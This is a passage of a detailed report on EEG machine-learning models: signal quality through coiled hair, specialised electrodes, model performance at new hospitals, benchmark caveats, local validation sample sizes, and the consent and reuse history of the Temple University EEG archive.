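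Before the visit, Black staff spoke with Black participants and Asian staff with Asian participants. They scheduled around hair appointments, advised against oils and gels, and worked out with each person how to braid the hair to keep the middle of the scalp exposed. The team then used only eight dry electrodes, with flexible prongs that part the hair. Seven sat along the midline of the head and one on the forehead.

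Participants listened to 50 sounds while sitting and another 50 while standing. In each set, 40 were a frequent tone, five a rare tone and five a novel sound. The researchers measured the P3, a brain response that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after a sound. Their main measure of quality was the standardised measurement error, which estimates how far noise could throw off a person's average response:

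error in amplitude = standard deviation across single sounds / √(number of sounds)

They estimated the error in the timing of the response by repeatedly resampling the sounds.

A finding of no significant difference would mean little in a sample this small, so Fakorede and colleagues used two one-sided tests. In this method, researchers choose a margin in advance and call the groups equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The margins were 1.64 microvolts for amplitude and 34.62 milliseconds for timing.

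The groups were equivalent in 16 of 18 comparisons, although the researchers write in one sentence of the results that all 18 were. The two comparisons that failed both involved the amplitude of the response to rare tones, which was calculated from at most five sounds per person. When the researchers limited the second group to its nine people with textured hair, the groups were equivalent in 15 of 18 comparisons.

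However, the equivalence margins were very wide. Fakorede and colleagues based them on typical values of the error, so a group could have about twice the typical error and still be near the limit. For frequent tones while sitting, the average amplitude error was 0.60 microvolts in White participants. An average of 2.2 microvolts in the other group, more than three times as large, would still have fallen inside the margin. For timing, the margin was larger than either group's average error in every condition, so even a group with no error would have counted as equivalent to the other.

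For the same frequent tones, the error in the underrepresented group was 0.14 microvolts higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.17 lower to 0.45 higher. The data are therefore compatible with an error 75% larger than in White participants. Given the spread in these results, showing that the two groups' errors are within 20% of each other would take roughly 330 people per group. Fakorede and colleagues published no power calculation.

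The difference in data loss between the groups is similarly uncertain. Overall, the team rejected 8.3% of stretches of recording from White participants and 9.9% from the others. Almost all the losses came while participants were standing, when the rates were 15.9% and 19.7%. Individuals varied so much that the true gap while standing could be as large as about 20 percentage points in either direction.

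The study provides decent evidence against a very large drop in quality. The timing error was slightly lower in the underrepresented group in all six combinations of sound and posture. But everyone had the adapted preparation and electrodes, so the results can't show how much these helped compared with a standard cap.

The study also provides little evidence about the sides of the head, where Fakorede and colleagues note that hair is often thickest. Ceribell's headband, which records from the sides, lacks seven of the study's eight electrode positions. Temporal lobe epilepsy, one of the main targets of clinical EEG, would also show up mostly on electrodes the study left out.

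### Electrodes made for coiled hair

Etienne and colleagues designed an electrode that uses the hair to hold it in place. Their Sevo electrode is a clip, similar to a barrette, that grips the cornrows on either side and presses the electrode against the exposed scalp between them. They braided one side of the head in eight African American volunteers, in straight rows that left the standard 10-20 positions clear, and left the other side unbraided. The table shows the highest average impedance over 40 minutes, in kilohms:

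| Frequency | Standard electrode, unbraided | Standard electrode, cornrows | Sevo electrode, cornrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz | 4,540 | 2,370 | 239 |
| 1,000 Hz | 615 | 503 | 22.6 |

At 30 Hz, braiding alone roughly halved the impedance, and the Sevo electrode reduced it by another factor of ten. The simple braiding takes about ten minutes. Etienne and colleagues did not test whether the EEG recordings improved.

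Two small follow-up studies compared Sevo electrodes with traditional ones in epilepsy patients. Kwasa, Etienne and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Evaluation of Sevo Systems*, recorded two patients, and Mahajan, Mensah-Agyekum and colleagues (2022), in *Sevo Electrodes Outperform Traditional Electrodes in EEG Quality for Coarse, Curly Hair*, recorded six. Sevo did better on every measure of signal quality, including the share of time with acceptable data. Both comparisons were qualitative, and people who had helped design the electrode worked on both studies. The Pittsburgh hospital system UPMC also describes a study of the Sevo system whose collaborators include a company led by one of the inventors.

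A manufacturer now sells infant EEG nets with taller electrode holders that reach through curly hair, according to *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation*.

If a hospital uses special electrodes only for patients with coiled hair, the equipment will differ systematically between racial groups. If illness rates also differ between those groups, a machine-learning model could learn to predict illness from the type of electrode. Recording some patients of every hair type with both kinds of electrode would let developers check for this.

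### From a poor signal to a wrong diagnosis

These studies all measured contact, noise or lost data, and none ran a diagnostic model. No published study appears to have tested such a model's accuracy by hair type, and tests by race are nearly as hard to find. The filings for autoSCORE and Ceribell's seizure software contain no results by ethnicity, and *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* found that the studies it reviewed rarely reported participants' ethnicity.

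It is therefore unknown how much hair affects diagnosis by software, or in which direction. Noise could hide discharges and lower sensitivity, or a loose electrode could produce sharp waves that the software misclassifies as discharges, which would lower specificity. A modest rise in noise might make no difference to a model trained on many noisy hospital recordings. Marc Hanna, who supervises EEG technicians at a Maryland clinic, told KFF Health News that hair is not commonly a problem there. The risk may be greater with products that staff can fit after an hour's training, because those staff may have less experience working around braids.

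Accuracy figures can also hide a gap in diagnosis between groups, because testers usually calculate sensitivity only from the recordings they could use. Suppose a model detects 80% of epilepsy cases in usable recordings, whatever the patient's hair, but 2% of recordings are unusable in one group and 15% in another. Out of 100 patients with epilepsy in each group, it would find about 78 in the first and 68 in the second, but the published sensitivity would be 80% for both.

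A better test of EEG models could follow the one used for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Charpignon and colleagues describe how researchers compared oximeter readings with blood samples and found differences between racial groups. EEG has no equivalent of the blood sample, but a hospital could record the same patient with standard and improved electrodes and run the same model on both recordings. If the model's score changed more between recordings in patients with coiled hair, poor contact would be the likely cause. Jean Baptiste and colleagues already have simultaneous recordings from two systems in 400 children and plan to evaluate seizure detection.

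### What a hospital could log

Hospitals could collect much of the missing evidence during routine care:

| Stage | What to log |
|---|---|
| Booking | Appointments cancelled or refused because of hair |
| Fitting | Hair texture and style, amount of gel, time taken, impedance at each electrode |
| Recording | Impedance at the end, electrodes reattached, channels lost |
| Software | Share of the recording rejected, and any failure to give a result |
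| Follow-up | Repeat recordings and the final diagnosis |

Logging hair texture and style is more useful here than logging race alone, because people of the same race have very different hair. It also suggests remedies such as different electrodes or more fitting time. But hair texture can reveal something about a patient's ethnicity, so the log needs the same protection as other patient data.

There is no agreed pass mark for signal quality. SPR (2025), the Society for Psychophysiological Research's guidance on hairstyles for EEG, says that acceptable values "remain unclear". A hospital could instead compare the share of unusable recordings between its own patient groups and investigate any clear difference. Detecting a difference between 2% and 6% would take about 370 patients in each group, by the same formula as for autoSCORE. A busy EEG department could reach that number, but a smaller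 one would probably need to pool its counts with other hospitals.

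## Moving a model from one hospital to another

A different amplifier or filter changes the EEG signal from every patient at a hospital, whereas poor electrode contact through hair affects only some. A model that worked well where its developers tested it may therefore work badly at the next hospital. Most published accuracy figures don't measure how well a model works at a new hospital, because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients.

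### What changes between hospitals

*Generalizability of EEG-Based DEMENTIA Classifiers* (Belloli, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) combined dementia recordings from six collections in Latin America and Turkey. One Chilean centre recorded 128 channels at 2,048 samples per second, the Turkish centre 32 channels at 500, and the Brazilian centre 21 channels at 200.

Software has to convert such recordings to a common rate. Suppose a developer trains a network at 200 samples per second and a hospital feeds it unconverted recordings made at 500. A normal 10 Hz rhythm then takes 50 samples per cycle instead of 20, as a 4 Hz rhythm did in the training data. In an awake adult, a dominant 4 Hz rhythm would suggest disease. Mains hum also differs, at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in the United States, and a narrow filter set for one leaves the other in.

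The reference electrode is easier to deal with. If every channel has the same reference R, subtracting the average of all the channels removes it:

(Vᵢ − R) − mean(Vⱼ − R) = Vᵢ − mean(Vⱼ)

The result still depends on which electrodes go into the average, and no formula can recover the positions that a small headband leaves out.

Hospitals also differ in the patients they test. A specialist centre has more patients with epilepsy than a general clinic, and its cases are often more severe. More of its patients also take drugs that alter the EEG, such as benzodiazepines, which add fast activity.

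Finally, EEG readers differ in what they report. One department may call mild slowing in an 80-year-old normal for that age, while another calls it abnormal. A model's output for the same recording would then count as correct at one hospital and wrong at the other.

| What differs | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | Reprocess old recordings with the new hospital's settings and see whether the scores change | Convert recordings to a common format, or train on more kinds of equipment |
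| Who is ill | Compare how common and how severe the illness is, and which drugs patients take | Adjust the probabilities or the threshold |
| What experts call abnormal | Have readers from both hospitals label the same recordings | Agree on criteria and relabel |

If a model seems to miss abnormalities because the local readers over-report them, lowering its threshold will only make the model over-report them too.

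### More people, or more data from each person?

A developer who wants a model to work on new patients can record more people or record each person for longer. *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2025) tests the two separately. The paper uses "participant diversity" to mean only the number of people, not their age, sex or ethnicity.

They used three datasets, each with more than 1,000 participants:

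| Dataset | Task | Segment length |
|---|---|---|
| TUAB, from the Temple University archive | Normal or abnormal EEG | 2 seconds |
| CAUEEG, from a South Korean hospital | Normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia | 2 seconds |
| PhysioNet 2018 | Five sleep stages | 30 seconds |

From each, they drew training sets with a chosen number of people, n, and a chosen number of segments per person, m. A set of 4,000 segments could come from 100 people with 40 segments each or from 400 people with 10 each. They trained a new model on each combination of n and m, repeated this with up to 25 random draws, and tested every model on the same held-out people.

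Statistical theory predicts that these two sets will not be equally useful. When people differ from one another, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to:

1/√n + 1/√(mn)

The first term is 0.1 with 100 people and 0.05 with 400. The second term is 0.016 in both cases because the total number of segments is the same. These are rates rather than predicted errors, but they show why extra segments from the same people soon stop helping.

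The results for TUAB and CAUEEG fit this well. Training a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned patterns along the signal, on more people improved accuracy substantially, even when the total number of segments stayed the same. Using more segments per person made little difference. In sleep staging, by contrast, a training set of 25 people with as many segments from each as possible matched one of 400 people with five segments each.

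One likely reason is that a sleeper passes through several stages in a night and so supplies examples of several labels, while a person with dementia supplies only one, however long the recording. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that differences in anatomy or in how a disease appears could also be responsible. A network may also learn to recognise individual people. Lin (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, found that the share of variation in three models' outputs linked to the person's identity was 13 to 89 times what random data would give.

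The second model, mAtt, uses signal power and the correlations between channels, and showed the same patterns as the TCN. The third, LaBraM, is an EEG foundation model with far more weights. Trained from scratch, it was slightly less accurate than the other two on TUAB and CAUEEG and much less accurate on sleep, partly because it had to use shorter segments. It also gained more from extra segments per person, probably because large models need more data.

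Pretraining largely made up for this. On TUAB, pretrained LaBraM needed 10 to 20 segments per person to match the version without pretraining given 320, and it equalled or beat the smaller models. Adding altered copies of the training recordings did little for any model, with a few exceptions in sleep staging.

Accuracy rose sharply as the number of people increased from 25 to several hundred, then levelled off. Bomatter and Gouk estimate that doubling a dataset by recruiting another 1,600 people would add only about one percentage point. But these results are for adding people from the same source. They never tested a model trained on one dataset on another, so the levelling off doesn't show that a few hundred patients from one hospital are enough to train a model that works at another.

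### Testing at a hospital left out of training

Belloli and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They first trained and tested it within each centre, using different people for training and testing. They then ran a harder test, leaving one centre out of training and testing on that centre. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for local training and the second is for training only on other centres. The specificities come from the published counts.

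| Test centre | Patients / healthy people | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile 1 | 19 / 27 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 54% → 21% | 78% → 98% |
| Chile 2 | 38 / 30 | 0.76 → 0.82 | 81% → 88% | 59% → 53% |
| Turkey | 97 / 98 | 0.83 → 0.78 | 73% → 64% | 77% → 78% |
| Brazil | 78 / 91 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 63% → 86% | 75% → 44% |

Belloli and colleagues conclude that detection of Alzheimer's disease carries over well between centres, and the areas under the curve support this because they changed little. But the results at the model's threshold are much worse. In Brazil the model flagged about 119 of 169 people, although only 78 were ill. At the first Chilean centre it flagged about 5 of 46, although 19 were ill.

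The proportion of patients in the training data doesn't explain this, because it was about half in both cases. Age doesn't explain it either. The EEG tends to slow with age, as it does in Alzheimer's disease, so older healthy people should be wrongly flagged more often. But almost none of the healthy people at the first Chilean centre were flagged (mean age 74), compared with more than half of those in Brazil (mean age 61). The remaining possibilities are equipment, recording practice or some other difference between the patients, and this design can't separate them. All the recordings had gone through the same filters, resampling and average reference.

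Mild cognitive impairment was harder to detect. A model trained in Colombia had an area under the curve of only 0.57 when tested in Turkey. The Colombian data were part of the problem, because a model trained and tested within Colombia reached 0.52.

Seizure detectors also lose accuracy at new sites. Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, compared 23 models on seven seizure datasets with about 1,410 patients. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple linear readout (linear probing). When the readout was trained without labelled recordings from the test dataset, every model lost between a quarter and nearly half of its ability to detect seizures at a given rate of false alarms. None did as well as a network with random weights whose readout was trained on local labels, so for these models, some labelled local recordings helped more than all the pretraining.

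### Do foundation models transfer better?

Developers of EEG foundation models hope that pretraining on many sources will produce a model that works anywhere. To judge this fairly, the conventional model in the comparison must be well tuned. Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, searched for good settings for four foundation models and five conventional networks. This table gives the best tuned model of each kind, by balanced accuracy:

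| Task | Foundation model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal EEG (TUAB) | LaBraM, 80.8% | MSCFormer, 79.7% |
| Six types of EEG event (TUEV, also from Temple) | EEGPT, 56.2% | TS-SEFFNet, 48.6% |
| Imagined hand movement, 9 people | NeuroLM, 61.0% | EEGNet, 68.0% |
| Four emotions, 15 people | EEGPT, 38.9% | CSPNet, 36.9% |

The foundation models were significantly better on the two large clinical datasets, although their lead on TUAB was only about a point. EEGNet was significantly better on the imagined-movement task, even though it has fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights and NeuroLM has 253 million. Before tuning, EEGNet scored 49.8% on that task, which is no better than chance, so a developer who left it untuned could have reported that a foundation model easily beat it.

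None of these four tests involved a new hospital. Both Wang and colleagues and Bomatter and Gouk also used the wrong mains filter when they ran LaBraM on Temple's American recordings. They filtered at 50 Hz to match how LaBraM's developers had prepared their data, but American mains hum is at 60 Hz. The hum may do little harm if it is the same in every recording, but in a training set that mixes American and European hospitals, a network could use it to tell them apart.

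In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) shows that a linear readout of the output of each of five pretrained models could identify which dataset a recording came from, with an area under the curve of 1.000. The datasets differed in population, equipment and diagnoses, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, if illness rates differ between hospitals, a model can use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis, as it can with sex.

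Zare also tested the five models on 1,187 of the Korean recordings. They scored between 0.527 and 0.677 at separating normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, while a simple model using standard measurements of the signal scored 0.734. In a separate check, a version of REVE, the largest of the five, with random weights scored 0.667, compared with 0.570 for the pretrained version.

This seems to contradict Bomatter and Gouk, who found that pretraining helped on recordings from the same hospital. The results probably differ because Zare kept the pretrained networks fixed, whereas Bomatter and Gouk retrained all of LaBraM's weights on local labels. Pretraining appears to work well when followed by local training, but poorly as a substitute for it.

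PRISM, a model that Lahiri and colleagues pretrained with and without South Asian recordings, fits this explanation. The South Asian recordings came from several makes of machine, including Natus, Nihon Kohden and BPL. When they kept the pretrained network fixed, the version without these recordings did better on four of six standard tasks. When they retrained all the weights, the version with the recordings did as well or better on five. The differences were small, from 2.1 points better at detecting dementia to 3 points worse at sleep staging.

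The gain in separating epilepsy from its mimics was much larger, at 12.3 points. But the test patients came from Indian clinics that used Natus machines, and both versions had further training on 170 patients from the same dataset, so this wasn't a test on unfamiliar equipment or at an unseen hospital. The experiment suggests that pretraining on recordings like a hospital's own may help that hospital, but it doesn't show that varied pretraining helps at hospitals unlike any in the pool.

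Small differences between published scores also mean little without the details of the test. Lahiri and colleagues report that LaBraM scored 25% on a four-way task, no better than guessing, under the *EEG-Bench* protocol (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025). They report 49% on the same dataset under another protocol. The protocols differ in how they split the data, how long the segments are and when training stops.

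### Eleven disorders at one Harvard hospital

The Harvard Electroencephalography Database contains more than 280,000 recordings from four hospitals. In *Clinically Calibrated Machine Learning Benchmarks for Large-Scale Multi-Disorder EEG Classification*, Samanta, Mewada and colleagues (2025) used the database to train separate models for eleven categories of disorder. They report sensitivities of at least 75% in all eleven and above 80% in ten, including 91.2% for seizure disorders.

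Although the database is large, the study used 553 recordings from 191 patients at one hospital. The rarer disorders had very few test cases. The 85.7% sensitivity for peripheral nerve disorders is consistent with detecting 6 of 7 recordings, which would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 42% to nearly 100%. The 83.3% sensitivity for developmental delay is consistent with detecting 5 of 6.

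High sensitivity also came with many false positives. For cerebrovascular disease, the published rates imply that the model found 9 of 11 cases but wrongly flagged 32 of the other 100 recordings.

A more serious doubt is whether the training and test sets shared patients. Samanta and colleagues write that they put each patient in only one set. But the published rates fit a test set containing 111 recordings, exactly a fifth of the total, and, in at least ten of the eleven categories, a fifth of the recordings with that disorder. A random split by recording would produce these proportions, but a split by patient would do so only by luck, because patients averaged about three recordings each. If some patients were in both sets, the model's ability to recognise them might explain why the area under the curve was 98.5% for peripheral nerve disorders, whose effects on the EEG are weak and indirect,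 but only 85.9% for seizures.

This kind of leak can be hard to spot in a summary table. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, a review of spike detectors, lists one whose developers cut recordings from 11 patients into overlapping one-second segments and split them randomly between training and test data, so parts of the same second could be in both.

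If the split was sound, the Harvard results support further work on screening for several disorders at once, and they give other teams at that hospital a baseline. They can't support a claim about another hospital, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge. Even the labels might not be comparable between hospitals, because they come from diagnosis codes in patients' records, and the same condition may be coded differently elsewhere.

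### What the remedies gain

Harmonisation means converting every recording to the same sampling rate, filters, channels and reference. It takes little work and prevents gross errors, such as a 10 Hz rhythm being read as 4 Hz, but the evidence that it is enough is weak. Belloli and colleagues harmonised their data, and the sensitivities still varied widely between centres. Zare could still tell datasets apart after harmonising the inputs to REVE. Neither study measured how much worse the results would have been without harmonisation.

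Adding local patients to the training set has clearer benefits. When Belloli and colleagues trained on pooled recordings from all the centres, specificity in Brazil rose from 44% to 67%, while sensitivity fell from 86% to 75%. Sensitivity at the first Chilean centre rose from 21% to 36%. For mild cognitive impairment in Turkey, the area under the curve rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but training on Turkish patients alone gave 0.68, so the Colombian recordings added almost nothing.

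A hospital that can't retrain the model may still be able to recalibrate it. If the only difference is how common the illness is, a simple correction works:

local odds = model's odds × (odds of illness locally / odds of illness in the training data)

Suppose half the training patients were ill and the model gives a new patient a 70% probability of being ill. At a clinic where only 10% of patients are ill, correcting for the lower rate reduces that probability to 21%. This correction assumes that ill patients' recordings look the same in both places, and that healthy patients' recordings do too.

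When the scores themselves have shifted, Platt scaling can help. It fits two numbers, a and b, to recordings with known diagnoses:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Belloli and colleagues tried this with almost no gain: the mean squared error of the probabilities fell by at most 0.03, and by 0.00 for Alzheimer's disease at every centre. They appear to have fitted a and b on recordings from the training centres, which can't show a shift at a new centre. Fitting them on local recordings might have worked much better. In Brazil, where the area under the curve was 0.79, sensitivity and specificity could each be about 70%, instead of 86% and 44%, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

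Moving the threshold can also make a small improvement look large. Samanta and colleagues raised sensitivity for developmental delay from 33.3% to 83.3%, which meant detecting three more of the six test cases. Neither a new threshold nor Platt scaling changes the order in which a model ranks patients, so recalibration can't fix a model that barely separates ill from healthy people.

When readers at two hospitals disagree about what is abnormal, retraining the model on local labels will make it match the local readers' judgments, including their mistakes. Before retraining, it is better to have readers from both hospitals label the same recordings, without seeing the model's output or each other's answers, and then settle their disagreements.

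### How many recordings a local test needs

A hospital that wants to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, can use this formula for the number of abnormal recordings:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

Here p is the sensitivity it expects. If p is 80%, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. The hospital needs more recordings than that in total, because some will be normal:

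| Expected sensitivity | Abnormal recordings | Total if 30% are abnormal | Total if 5% are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 323 | 1,077 | 6,460 |
| 80% | 246 | 820 | 4,920 |
| 90% | 139 | 464 | 2,780 |

A department that records 1,500 patients a year, 30% of them with abnormal EEGs, would collect 246 abnormal recordings in about six and a half months. It could also use past recordings if they were made on its current equipment. With the 574 normal recordings in the same sample, the department could estimate specificity to within about 2.5 percentage points if the true value is around 90%.

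These totals assume one recording per patient. If patients averaged 2.9 recordings each, as in the Harvard study, and results from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the hospital would need about 1.95 times as many abnormal recordings, or 480. Even with one recording per patient, it would need 246 abnormal recordings from children and another 246 from adults to know the sensitivity in each group this precisely.

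The abnormal recordings in the test should not come only from the original reports, because those reports omit any abnormality the first reader missed. A second reader could check a random sample of the recordings reported as normal.

Much smaller tests can detect a severe drop in sensitivity. If a model's true sensitivity is 80%, the chance that it finds 15 or fewer of 30 abnormal recordings is well below one in a thousand. A hospital could run 30 such recordings through the software in a day, before any patient's care depends on it, and a result that low would be reason enough to stop and look for the cause.

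## The Temple University archive: patient recordings reused for training

Developers need recordings from many patients and many kinds of equipment, but most hospitals keep theirs private. Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia has shared thousands of its patients' recordings with outside researchers. Its archive, the TUH EEG Corpus, supplied the data for several of the tests of sex detection and transfer described earlier, and companies now use it to train commercial models. The recordings were made during ordinary care, and probably no one asked the patients for permission to reuse them.

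### From 1,500 CD-ROMs to a public archive

*The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus* (Obeid and Picone, 2016) describes how the team built the archive. They copied old EEGs from more than 1,500 CD-ROMs, converted them to an open file format and matched each one with the neurologist's report. The release it describes had 16,986 sessions from 10,874 patients. Direct costs were less than $100,000, or under $6 a session. The US military research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the university funded the work.

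The patients came from outpatient clinics, emergency rooms, epilepsy monitoring and intensive care, according to *Automatic Analysis of EEGs Using Big Data and Hybrid Deep Learning Architectures*. Some would have been too ill to discuss research.

Published counts of the archive's recordings differ. The Neural Engineering Data Consortium, the Temple group that runs the archive, lists 26,846 recordings from 2002 to 2017 on its current download page, *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources*. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues count over 69,000 recordings from 14,987 patients, totaling 27,062 hours. The larger number is probably a count of individual files, because Temple splits long sessions into several files.

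Obeid and Picone removed the 18 types of identifier listed in US health privacy rules, including names and dates of birth. They replaced hospital numbers with random codes and stored the key to those codes offline. They kept age and sex, and the folder names also gave the date of each recording. The US list covers dates more exact than the year, and the paper doesn't explain whether the team shortened or shifted the recording dates.

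The age data need checking before anyone uses them to compare accuracy between age groups. Obeid and Picone give a mean age of 51.6 and a standard deviation of 55.9 years, which is impossible for ages between 0 and 110. This may just be a misprint.

Early releases also included the neurologists' reports, with each patient's history and medications, after the team had removed identifying details. The Neural Engineering Data Consortium no longer distributes these reports. Instead, researchers can email a short program that searches them, which Temple runs before returning the names of the matching files. This keeps the text at Temple, but someone who sent enough searches could work out much of what a report contains. People who downloaded the earlier releases may still have the reports. One subset, of 100 people with epilepsy and 100 without, still comes with information on diseases and medications.

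### Who may download it

In 2016, anyone with a valid email address could register with the archive. By December 2021 it had over 5,000 subscribers and was gaining about 35 a week, according to *Recent Advances in the TUH EEG Corpus* (Buckwalter, Chhin and colleagues, 2021).

Applicants sign the current application form (Neural Engineering Data Consortium, 2025) and give an email and postal address at an institution. Staff review each form by hand. Users promise not to pass the data on, try to re-identify anyone or use the data for malicious purposes. They also promise to delete their copies when they finish. They may use the recordings for "research and technology development". An older project page explicitly allows "research and commercialization purposes".

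These terms cover the recordings, but the form doesn't mention models trained on them. A developer can sign it, train a model and publish the weights. People who download the weights have made no promise to Temple about re-identification or malicious use.

### What the ethics approval covered

Obeid and Picone write that they had full approval from Temple's institutional review board, which oversees research ethics. They don't mention patient consent or a waiver of it. They also write that they followed the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics. It requires consent for research on identifiable data unless getting consent is impossible or impracticable and an ethics committee approves. The team had to handle identifiable records to remove the identifiers, and many of the recordings were years old when the project began. Most likely, nobody asked the patients and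 the board waived consent.

Under the US research rules in force at the time, a review board could waive consent on four conditions. The research had to pose no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver. The waiver could not harm patients' rights or welfare, and researchers had to give patients relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

For the older recordings, the board could reasonably have found it impracticable to get consent. Some patients had presumably died or moved away, and if tracing and contacting each one cost $20, reaching all 10,874 would have cost about $217,000, more than twice the direct cost of the whole project.

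The same argument is weaker for newer recordings. Temple was still adding about 2,500 sessions a year when Obeid and Picone published their paper, and the archive now includes recordings up to 2017. The technologist who attached each patient's electrodes could also have given them a notice about the archive.

US rules generally don't treat work on de-identified recordings as research on human subjects if the researcher cannot readily identify anyone, so later users often need no ethics approval of their own. *Get a New Perspective on EEG* (2023) gives this kind of reason for not seeking approval, stating that there is "no way of tracing the data back to the subjects". That is too strong, since Temple kept a key, and the next section examines whether outsiders could identify patients from the signal. Temple's original approval may be the only ethics review that many uses of the archive receive.

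### Four ways to authorise reuse

A hospital that wants to share recordings has four main options for handling consent. With specific consent, the patient agrees to one described study. With broad consent, the patient agrees once to future research that is not yet specified. In an opt-out system, the hospital tells patients about the reuse and includes everyone who doesn't object. With a waiver, the ethics board lets researchers use the recordings without asking patients.

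Each would have produced a different Temple archive:

| Route | Who would be included | Who would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Patients whom staff could reach and who agreed to that study | Most earlier patients, people too ill to decide and people who refused; staff would have to ask again for each new purpose |
| Broad consent at the EEG visit | Patients who agreed, for any research the wording covers | Earlier patients, people who refused and people too ill to decide, unless a relative could agree for them |
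| Opt-out | Everyone who received a notice and did not object | People who objected, and earlier patients whom a notice could not reach |
| Waiver | Everyone with a usable recording and report | Nobody, because nobody had the chance to refuse |

Specific consent gives patients the most control but doesn't suit a foundation model, whose later uses are unknown when it is trained. Broad consent suits it better, but the uses a patient can expect depend on the wording. A patient who agreed to "future research on health and disease" could reasonably expect a diagnostic tool to result, but probably not a headband that measures concentration at work.

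### Does asking for consent skew the sample?

Some of the clearest evidence that requiring consent can skew medical data comes from stroke patients. Tu, Willison and colleagues (2004) found in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* that only 39% of eligible patients joined in the registry's first phase and 51% in its second. In hospital, 6.9% of enrolled patients died, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't enroll. A study of only the enrolled patients would therefore have put the death rate at less than half its true value.

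The Temple archive would probably have had a similar problem, because it includes intensive care. Suppose a hospital has 7,000 outpatients and 3,000 intensive care patients, and 80% of the first group and 30% of the second consent. Intensive care patients would make up 14% of the archive, compared with 30% of the hospital's patients. If a model detected 85% of abnormal recordings in outpatients and 70% in intensive care, and abnormal recordings were equally common in both groups, its sensitivity would be 82.9% on the archive but 80.5% across all the hospital's patients.

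That error is small, and publishing separate results for the two groups would remove it. The bigger problem is that patients who consent may differ from those who don't, even within each group. If the sickest patients in intensive care can't consent, the 900 who remain will be healthier than the 2,100 who are missing, and reweighting by ward can't correct for that. An opt-out system would lose fewer of these patients, although it gives little choice to someone who is unconscious when the notice arrives.

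### From the archive into products

Hanley and colleagues report that several models were trained on the recordings. Emotiv, a company that sells consumer EEG headsets, trained a foundation model on the Temple archive and its own data. Neurosity, another headset company, released an open model built on Temple data, probably with recordings from its own device. An older page, the Neural Engineering Data Consortium's *Project Resources*, describes a system called AutoEEG that a Temple group was also developing on more than 28,000 EEGs "as part of a commercialization effort".

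Hanley and colleagues argue that foundation models remove a limit that used to protect patients. Earlier models depended on labels, so developers mostly used an archive of labelled seizures to build seizure detectors. A company might profit, but the use stayed close to what a patient could have expected. The developer of a foundation model doesn't have to choose a purpose before training it.

They illustrate this with a participant who agreed to the use of de-identified recordings in future research. A university team trains a model on them for clinical diagnosis, which seems reasonable, and then publishes it. Companies use the model to build clinical tools, and a surveillance firm later adapts it to track employees' stress and attention. Each step is technically easy, but neither the participant nor the university could reasonably have expected that result.

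Patient recordings could be put to unexpected uses even without foundation models. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues trained an ordinary network to detect sex from Temple recordings, using only the basic patient information that came with them as labels. A patient who had an EEG for a suspected seizure would hardly have expected that. Foundation models make such uses much easier and more varied.

Hanley and colleagues propose several safeguards that developers and archives could adopt now:

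- New consent forms should state that the recordings may train general-purpose models, including commercial and non-clinical ones.
- Developers should check the original terms of old datasets. If those terms did not anticipate foundation models, developers should avoid the data unless they have further authorisation or a strong justification.
- When a developer combines datasets, the strictest terms should apply to all of them for now.
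- If the risks of a model are unclear, its developer should offer controlled access instead of publishing the weights.
- Developers should specify what they will give back to the institutions and communities behind the data, such as cheaper access for poorly funded hospitals.

The second safeguard is hard to apply to the Temple archive. If the board waived consent, there are no consent terms to check, and the archive's conditions allow technology development. A developer could conclude that the use is allowed, or that patients who never consented deserve more caution than those who gave limited consent. The more cautious reading seems closer to what Hanley and colleagues intend. Developers would then need a strong justification for each use, and someone else should probably judge whether it is strong enough.

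### What broad reuse makes possible

The best justification for reuse is medical research that narrow permissions would prevent. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, affects about one person in a million each year. Hanley and colleagues estimate that an institution might need ten years to collect around 100 cases for an ordinary detector, or 20 years if only half the patients agreed to take part. The disease also causes rapid dementia, so relatives would often have to decide for the patient.

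Pretraining on other patients' recordings might reduce the number of cases needed. Hanley and colleagues report that BrainWave, a foundation model, learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from only five examples. This is encouraging for a common disease, but it doesn't show that five cases would be enough for a rare one.

Large archives also let outsiders look for bias. Much of the evidence on how networks detect sex comes from Temple recordings, and no patient in 2005 could have consented specifically to those studies, which nobody had thought of yet. Similarly, the Harvard database links recordings to diagnosis codes for many conditions, which let Samanta and colleagues test models for eleven categories of disorder.

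These benefits justify wide medical use of the recordings, but not unlimited use. Testing a seizure detector for bias doesn't require giving the recordings to a company that monitors office workers. Medical and consumer uses are not always easy to separate, however. Hanley and colleagues suggest that a model on a consumer headset could help diagnose rare diseases in places with few doctors, so a ban on all consumer products would also rule out this medical use.

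### Harvard's stricter terms

The Harvard Electroencephalography Database shows that a large archive can have tighter rules. Sun, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Harvard Electroencephalography Database*, describe recordings from four Boston hospitals:

| | Temple | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
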